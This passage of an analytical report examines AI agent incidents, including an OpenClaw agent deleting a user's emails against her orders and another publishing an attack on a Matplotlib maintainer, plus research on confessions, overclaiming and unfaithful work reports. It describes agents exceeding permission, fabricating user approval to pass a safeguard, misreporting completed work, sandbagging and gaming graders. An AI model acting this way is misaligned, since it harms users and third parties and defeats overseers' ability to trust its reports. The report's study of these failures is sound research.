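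The agent didn't need any memory to answer yes, because Yue's question restated the rule. She could have asked, "What instructions did you have about this inbox when you started?" If the agent had then supplied the rule unaided, that would have shown that it could read the rule somewhere at that point, perhaps in a saved file. It still might not have been able to read the rule an hour earlier.

Neither explanation accounts for the agent continuing after Yue told it to stop. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a documentation page, says that recent messages stay intact when older ones are summarized, so compaction should not have removed her orders. Perhaps the software held her messages until the agent finished its run of commands, so the model didn't receive them in time. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, but she had sent longer phrases.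 If the model did receive her messages in time, it continued against direct orders, and compaction is at most part of the cause.

Yue's own explanation is also a claim about the cause, and it is unverified. She had access to the computer the agent ran on, but in her quoted posts she doesn't say whether she read the summary or inferred what was missing from it. When someone suggested another possible cause, that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. "That's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

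TechCrunch could not independently verify what had happened to the inbox. Its article, which appears in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), suggests the agent may have reverted to its instructions for the toy inbox. This fits Yue's explanation, since an agent that loses its newest instruction may follow an older one. CoClaw, a community site, says the sources it reviewed don't independently confirm that compaction caused the loss, but the Daily Star reported as fact that the summary had omitted the rule.

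### How often summaries lose a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure Yue described, using an experiment modeled on her case. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, but told it not to act until they said so. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

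So this agent had nearly always lost the rule before breaking it. That makes Yue's explanation more likely than knowing disobedience, but it doesn't prove what happened in her case. The experiment used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the model behind Yue's agent may have behaved differently. The 100 sessions also came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so a single bad summary affected five sessions.

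In 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule, the agent deleted nothing. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one kind of failure, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. An agent that later read such a statement in its transcript might wrongly report that it had permission.

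*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found an even clearer link between a missing rule and a violation. The agents tested had to follow rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. In a comparison covering five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

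An instruction like Yue's seems especially easy to lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and used a language model to check which of 269 user instructions survived the next summary; 19% did not. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a rule about asking first.

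The losses also build up over a session. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out once is usually missing from then on. Rules were lost even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. The average number left out per summary differed widely between models, at 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

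### The file on Yue's computer

Yue could probably settle the question herself. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the full conversation stays on disk after compaction, and the software saves the summary in the session transcript. The transcript should show what the agent could read before it ran each command.

| What the session file shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| The summary omits the rule, and the deletions come afterward | Yue is right that the agent had lost the rule |
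| The summary keeps the rule | The rule was in the context window, and the agent broke it |
| The summary omits the rule, but the agent read it again in its notes | The rule was in the context window, and the agent broke it |
| The deletions began before compaction | Compaction didn't cause them |

Before compacting a session, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important information to memory files. If the agent saved Yue's rule, the rule could have remained in a file even if the summary omitted it, but the model would still have had to read that file before acting.

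Nobody seems to have published the transcript. Yue had a good reason not to, since it probably contains the text of her email, but she could release just the summary and the times of the first deletions. Someone with the full transcript could also repeat Chen's test by restoring the rule to the summary and rerunning the session on a copy of the inbox. If the deletions stopped, that would be strong evidence for Yue's explanation.

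The agent told Yue that it had saved the incident in its memory as a hard rule to show the plan, get approval and then act, and promised, "It won't happen again." Tom's Hardware notes that the file the agent edited, MEMORY.md, effectively survives compaction, so the rule is safer there than in a chat message. The promise is less reliable, given that Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes after an employee questioned them and was offering them again within days.

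The memory file could also preserve a mistaken explanation of why the emails disappeared. If the agent recorded that it had remembered the rule and broken it, later sessions will start from that account. The agent could repeat its February answer months later just by reading its note. If the transcript shows that the rule was missing, Yue should correct the note too.

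## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, February 2026

In the same month that Yue's agent cleared out her inbox, another OpenClaw agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month and is used to draw charts in the Python programming language. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, published a blog post on February 11, 2026, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

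In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four articles with that title, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, a person claiming to be the operator gave an unsigned account. Lemkin, Crane and Yue knew what instructions they had given their agents, but Shambaugh couldn't see this agent's instructions, so he couldn't tell whether someone had ordered the attack.

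### The closed request

The agent had proposed a faster equivalent to replace a function that combines arrays of numbers. It reported that this cut the running time by 36%. Willison (2026) noted that the task was labelled "Good first issue" on Matplotlib's public list. Projects use this label for easy tasks that let newcomers learn. In his second article, Shambaugh writes that he spent more time describing the task than doing it himself would have taken. Matplotlib also requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code.

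In his closing comment, reproduced in DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the maintainer noted that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was "intended for human contributors". About 30 minutes later, the agent replied with a link to what it called "a detailed response about your gatekeeping behavior".

### The agent's reasons

The agent titled its post "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It wrote that Shambaugh had closed the request because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome and because an agent's work threatened him, which it called "insecurity, plain and simple".

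The first part is roughly right. Shambaugh did close the request because an agent had sent it, and he hadn't reviewed the code. The second part is a guess about another person's feelings. Shambaugh had given a different reason, and the agent had read it. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes a line from the post in which the agent scoffs at the idea of "human contributors learning". The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone. Even so, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

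A second post the same day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), is the nearest thing to a public log of the agent's actions. It describes how the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote a "scathing blog post", published it and linked to it from the closed request. It includes the commands, under a comment that reads "Research the target", and ends with lessons such as "Fight back". The agent says its first link had the wrong format and that it had to post the comment again. The link DeepakNess copied is consistent with this, as it lacks the date that appears in the address given in the second post.

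The agent then apologized in the code discussion and on its blog. According to Gizmodo, it wrote that it was "de‑escalating" and "will do better about reading project policies before contributing". Failing to read the policies might explain why it submitted the change, but not why it published an attack on the person who enforced them. The agent also promised to focus on "the work, not the people", which addresses the attack but doesn't explain it.

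The agent first discussed its supervision in a later comment, quoted in Shambaugh's third article. Responding to the argument that an operator is responsible for an agent's conduct, it wrote that "MJ" had deployed it and, only after the Matplotlib incident, had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". MJ was the agent's own name, so it seemed to be saying that it had deployed and instructed itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

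### "You respond, dont ask me"

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator rotated between several AI models.

Shambaugh quotes much of the operator's account in his fourth article. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the changes. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders to check for replies, and to blog often about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually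 answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and said they hadn't read the post before it went up. Their account includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so "did" is almost certainly a slip for "did not". The operator said their only reply after the agent reported negative reactions was "you should act more professional".

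The account leaves out whether the agent reported the rejection before it wrote the attack. If it did, and received the usual answer, the operator knew about the dispute and told the agent to handle it alone. The operator would then have been involved in the agent's decision without ordering the attack.

### The personality file

OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md that describes who they are and how they should behave. The operator published a file that they said was Rathbun's. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, "call things out", and always support free speech. The most relevant instruction, headed "Don’t stand down", is "Don’t let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary."

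These lines could easily have encouraged the attack. If the agent treated the closed request as bullying, it had an instruction to push back, and the operator had already given it a blog where it could. But the file also contains "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule", and "charm over cruelty". The attack is hard to reconcile with either instruction, so another run with the same file might have produced a polite reply or none at all.

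It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they couldn't tell when "Don’t stand down" and the free speech line had appeared or changed. The operator suggested that the agent had picked up material from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. Shambaugh points to spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" as signs of a human writer.

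The punctuation is another clue, though a weak one. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's account used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. In his copy of SOUL.md, only the "Don’t stand down" paragraph has curly apostrophes, so a person may have typed it in a word processor and pasted it in. But some language models also produce curly apostrophes, and this agent ran on several models.

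A saved history of the file would be much better evidence. The file also requires the agent to tell the user whenever it changes the text. If the agent added the line and followed that rule, it should have sent the operator a message about it.

### The two accounts side by side

| Point | The agent's account | The operator's account | Verdict on the agent's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the attack | The agent | The agent, with no human review | Publication on its blog confirmed, sole authorship unverified |
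| Why Shambaugh closed the request | Prejudice and insecurity | No explanation | Agent's identity confirmed as the reason, his feelings untestable |
| When corrective guidance came | After the attack | After the attack | Unverified |
| What the guidance was | To work things out and not waste tokens arguing | To act more professionally | Unverified |
| Who deployed the agent | "MJ" | An unnamed person | Contradicted, if MJ means the agent |
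| Who wrote SOUL.md | "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." | Unsure about two of the lines | Unverified |

The operator's and agent's accounts match on when the guidance came but differ on what it was. The operator says their whole response to the negative feedback was "act more professional", while the agent puts two quite different phrases in quotation marks. The agent may have paraphrased, or quoted a later message about another project, or the operator may have given more instructions than they admitted. The original messages would show which explanation is correct.

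If the operator's account of the timing is right, the apology may have been a response to that message. As far as anyone knows, Rathbun's operator didn't ask for an apology, unlike the user who requested Grok's letter in January, but an agent told to act more professionally after a public row is quite likely to write one. In the apology as Gizmodo quotes it, the agent presents the change of course as its own decision.

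### What the agent could have known

According to SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, the agent wakes up "fresh" each session and its files are its memory. That file and any instructions the agent had received in that session were therefore probably in its context window when it wrote the attack. It could have written that it had standing orders to blog, push back and respond without asking. *Two Hours of War* mentions none of this and presents the attack as a response to Shambaugh's conduct alone.

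The post doesn't mention an operator, but this is weak evidence about whether a person ordered the attack. The post was written for the public in the voice of an aggrieved contributor, and agents' reports leave out most of what happened even when nobody is hiding anything. An operator who wanted the attack to look spontaneous could also have told the agent not to mention them.

The agent probably couldn't have known some other facts. The operator had given it separate accounts to keep their identity from leaking, so it may never have seen the operator's name. That could explain the odd remark about MJ, since a model asked about its operator might well give its own name if that was the only one attached to its accounts and files. The agent also couldn't tell from the text of SOUL.md who had written each line, so "maybe it was written for me" was one of its more accurate statements.

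If the operator switched models between the attack and the apology, the model that apologized had not written the attack. It could read the post and any notes about it, but it had no more access than Shambaugh did to the computation that produced the post.

### Can the operator be trusted?

The operator's account appeared on the agent's blog, so its writer had control of the site, but Shambaugh notes that both the account and the SOUL.md it includes may be invented. The agent published a nearly identical copy of the file, without the last several lines, in a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". The copy is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator controlled the agent's computer and could have put any text there.

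Admitting to so little supervision would normally count in the operator's favor because it is embarrassing. But the operator wrote anonymously, so the admission didn't hurt their reputation, and carelessness is a much less serious charge than ordering a personal attack. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it. He puts the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that there was no autonomous agent at all, only a person writing the post or prompting a chatbot by hand, at 5%. (His own articles are the safest source for his views, because Ars Technica published quotations from him that an AI had invented, and later withdrew the story.)

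His main evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. With help from a reader, he found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that it published the attack eight hours into that period. The research and writing were also done too fast for a person working by hand.

This is strong evidence against a human pretending to be a bot, but much weaker evidence against a human giving orders, because an operator can type "write a post calling him out" in a few seconds and leave the rest to the agent. The GitHub data records what the account did, not the messages it received. Anyone could use it to check whether the attack began at one of the agent's scheduled times, which would be a sharper test. If it did, a routine check for replies probably triggered it. An unscheduled start would suggest another trigger, possibly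 a message from the operator.

Shambaugh also argues that a troll wouldn't have apologized and stopped, and that the operator seems to have been absent because the attack stayed online after the apology. But an operator alarmed by the publicity could have ordered the apology, and one who was enjoying it could have left the post up.

Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo thought that a careless person had directed the agent "to churn out hyperbolic blog posts under tight constraints". It had found an earlier post on the blog that was a template full of blanks, with phrases such as "The key insight was that". Gizmodo was partly right, since the operator later confirmed telling the agent to blog often. But the template is for reporting lessons learned and contains nothing about attacking people, and the operator also told the agent to "respond how you want", which is the opposite of a tight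 constraint.

One commenter on Shambaugh's blog, Évelyne, thought the attack was too unlike the agent's usual tone, and suspected that a person was playing the agent as a character and took revenge when Shambaugh rejected it. Another reader, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The reader is right that autonomy can't be proved without the prompt, but the same is true of claims that a person steered the attack. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, though perhaps a little high given how much of the evidence comes from the operator.

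He thinks the answer makes little difference to the public, since automated harassment is easy and dangerous either way. But it is important for judging the agent's public explanation, which left out the main cause if the operator ordered the attack.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported on February 21 that the operator was deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, so the best evidence may already be gone. The virtual machine and server would normally have held the session logs, the operator's messages and any earlier versions of SOUL.md. Researchers could still give the published version to several models, have a maintainer reject the models' code a few hundred times, and count the attacks. If attacks were common, the operator's story would be easier to believe. If there were none, it would seem more likely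 that a person ordered the attack, though the researchers might have picked the wrong model.

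## Experiments that compare confessions with known misbehavior

In an experiment, unlike in the attack on Shambaugh, researchers can run the model themselves and keep the full log, or set a task whose outcome they can check. They can then measure how often a model admits what it did, leaves the failure out, or admits to something it didn't do, which can't be calculated from published incidents.

### A second report, rewarded only for honesty

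*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2025, describes a way to train models to report their own violations. The researchers used a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that writes out reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), after the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession, which is a report on that answer. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

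The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give the kinds that receive a high score, or reward. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a second one for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's summary of the paper, also titled *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time and otherwise trained the model on ordinary tasks.

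The judge that scores the confession doesn't know whether the model really broke a rule, so a model could in principle learn to deceive the judge too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting a violation is usually easier than deceiving the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns a higher reward on the task. If a confession that hides the cheating also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest confession earns a higher reward as long as pointing to the cheating convinces the judge more than half the time.

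OpenAI tested confessions with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong, and the judge became worse at spotting violations. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

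That kind of violation is easy to prove, because a judge who knows where to look can count the words in one sentence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that when a model says "this is fine", checking the statement is as hard as checking the answer. If the model had left a safety check out of a thousand lines of code, for example, the judge would have to review the code to find out. The near-perfect result probably doesn't carry over to failures like that.

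### Forty-four cases in a thousand

OpenAI also tested the trained model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucination and broken instructions. Averaged across these tests, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did as it was supposed to, not a share of its violations.

In 1,000 cases spread evenly over the tests, there would be 44 unconfessed violations. How good the confessions were depends on the total number of violations. The totals in the first column here are assumptions:

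| Violations in 1,000 cases | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of violations not confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 44% |
| 200 | 156 | 44 | 22% |
| 500 | 456 | 44 | 8.8% |

A model can also confess to something it didn't do. Suppose it broke an instruction in 200 of 1,000 cases and confessed in 156 of them, but also confessed in 40 of the other 800. Only 156 of its 196 confessions, or about 80%, would be true. False confessions were probably rare on these tests, because Barak and colleagues found that when the bad behavior hadn't occurred, the model usually denied it or didn't mention it, even before confession training.

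Barak and colleagues analyzed a newer training run and counted a confession as good only if the model named an instruction and admitted that its bad behavior had broken it. On most tests, the model had tended to say it was unsure before training, but gave good confessions more often afterward. It gave them less often on a test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. In that test, the model had information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly.

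The researchers read the apparent failures on that test and found that most were borderline. In those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold.

### Admitting a violation without explaining it

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. If so, the method helps least when a model doesn't recognize that it is wrong. Replit's agent probably told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it lacked the current documentation. A reward for honesty wouldn't have provided that documentation, though it might have made the agent more likely to express uncertainty.

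A confession can also report a violation correctly but explain its cause poorly. In its reasoning for one of the word-count letters, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labeled the sentences as if the counts were exact. The confession, as OpenAI paraphrases it, correctly reports that the letter broke the rule but describes this as a failed attempt to follow it. Someone who read only the confession would not learn that the model had planned to approximate.

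Barak and colleagues also tested how well a second model could detect influences on the first model's answer, such as a hint or a bias, when given either the first model's written reasoning or its confession. In many cases it did worse with the confession. They don't find this surprising, because confessions are meant to report broken instructions rather than influences. But customers who ask an agent why it failed often want to know what influenced it.

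Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much a model's access to its own earlier internal activity improves its confessions. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts. If both sets of confessions were equally accurate, the model would probably be relying only on the text.

### From o3 to current agents

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025) describes tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 by Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The model claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged these claims, it often made up more claims to defend them. When one user pointed out that a number the model had given as prime was not prime, the model blamed a copying error instead of admitting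 that it had never run the test it described.

OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes this history and tests three of OpenAI's later models, the GPT-5.6 series, and nine models from other developers.

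Researchers asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report the scope of their review. Each collection fit in the model's context window, and the researchers used logs to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

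| Model, 100 runs each | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The three GPT-5.6 models together gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Training o3's successors to admit when a task is impossible evidently didn't make them report reliably on tedious tasks that they could have completed.

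These rates are high partly because Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they at least told the reader that the review was unfinished.

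A more capable agent may also admit fewer failures. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer, on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks. It claimed success 331 times, including on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed, and never declared failure. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. Only 44.9% of its success claims were true. The stronger agent's claims were right more often mainly because it succeeded more often.

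### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and agents on real projects. They checked 435 work reports against the preceding logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The published error rates of their automatic checker imply that about one in five individual claims was false or unsupported.

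A separate classification covered 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated success. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its work, but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Another 25 presented an unproved cause as fact. In one case, an agent repairing an app that played no sound delegated an assessment, which suggested that one audio component might not be receiving data. The agent's final report named that component as the cause, though nothing in the session had established this.

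These numbers are shares of all the errors, not error rates for each kind of claim. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 62.7% of 20,641 claims in agents' reports asserted an action. If the reports Yang and colleagues studied had a similar mix of claims, agents seem to describe individual actions fairly accurately. However, the categories don't match exactly, since "I fixed the login page" asserts both an action and a success, and the agents in Smyth's experiment made many false claims about what they had read. Still, a claim to have run a certain command is probably more reliable than a claim to have checked everything.

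Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that in automated tests the model was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

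Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use Fable 5.1. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation, so it supplied a quotation of the user giving permission, which the user had never written. An agent questioned afterward could mistake the quotation for real permission, as with the invented approval in the inbox experiment. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

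### Concepts planted inside the model

Tests of agents' reports compare what the agents said with what they did. To check a model's claim about its internal state, researchers need to know what that state was, and the surest way is to create it. The main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the late-2025 study in which Anthropic planted "bread" in a Claude model, used internal patterns for 50 words. To find each pattern, the researchers recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about the word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. They told the model that someone might plant a thought in it, added one of the patterns to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

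To pass, the model had to report that a thought had been planted before it mentioned the word, and then identify the thought. Otherwise it might have read the answer in its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test only about 20% of the time. When nothing had been planted, the ordinary commercial models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, but that can't rule out a low rate. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would still give none in 100 trials about 13% of the time.

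Under these conditions, a "yes" from Opus 4.1 is strong evidence that a concept was planted, but a "no" is only weak evidence that none was. Suppose the researchers ran 1,000 trials and planted a concept in half of them. The model would detect about 100 of the planted concepts and miss about 400, and it would correctly answer "no" in the 500 trials without one. Only 500 of its roughly 900 "no" answers would be right.

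The false alarms also depended on the question and the model. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without a planted concept and 42% of trials with one. Only two of 50 answers from the trials with a planted concept suggested real introspection. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported planted thoughts that weren't there, and one of them most commonly named "apple" and "elephant".

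Even when the model answered correctly, the experiment confirmed only part of its answer. The model might correctly detect a thought about shouting but add that it seemed "overly intense", a detail the researchers suspect it made up. Lindsey, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* that the tests were "kind of on hard mode", since Claude had never been trained on such a task. Success rates may well be higher in more familiar settings. But an agent asked why it deleted a database isn't told that an influence has been planted. Even if it reports one influence correctly, that is no reason to believe the rest of its explanation.

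### When an angry customer asks

OpenAI's 4.4% figure can't be applied to an answer like the one Cursor's agent gave PocketOS. That agent ran on a Claude model, and Crane got an ordinary reply, not one trained with a separate reward for honesty. OpenAI calls its confession training a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. Its researchers also requested the confession right after the answer, while the whole exchange was still available to the model. A customer may ask hours later, after compaction has removed the relevant instruction or command.

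OpenAI's request was neutral too. OpenAI asked the model to go through its instructions and say which ones it had followed, so "I followed all of them" was an acceptable answer. A customer who asks "Why did you ignore me?" has already ruled that answer out. The low number of false confessions in OpenAI's tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confession to such a customer is true.

Yang and colleagues classified 40.28% of user messages about a disputed report as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. They didn't measure whether an angry message led to a less accurate admission. They also started from reports that earlier researchers had judged inaccurate, so their collection can't show how often an agent withdraws a true claim because a user is annoyed.

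Researchers could measure this by taking a few hundred sessions whose logs show what went wrong and asking the agent about each failure in three ways: with a neutral question, with a correct accusation, and with an angry accusation of something it hadn't done. They could repeat all three after compaction and score the claims about actions, damage and causes separately. The false accusation matters most, because an agent that always confesses would look perfectly honest in the other two versions.

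Challenging an agent can also improve its answer, if the agent responds by investigating. In one of Yang's cases, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. When the user objected, the agent reread its code and found that its routine was discarding every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The user could check that explanation against the code, and the agent didn't need to remember its earlier reasoning to give it.

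A customer who still has the log can also give it to a different model. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common errors in reports, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the software. The checker compared 2,356 claims with the logs and caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.71%.
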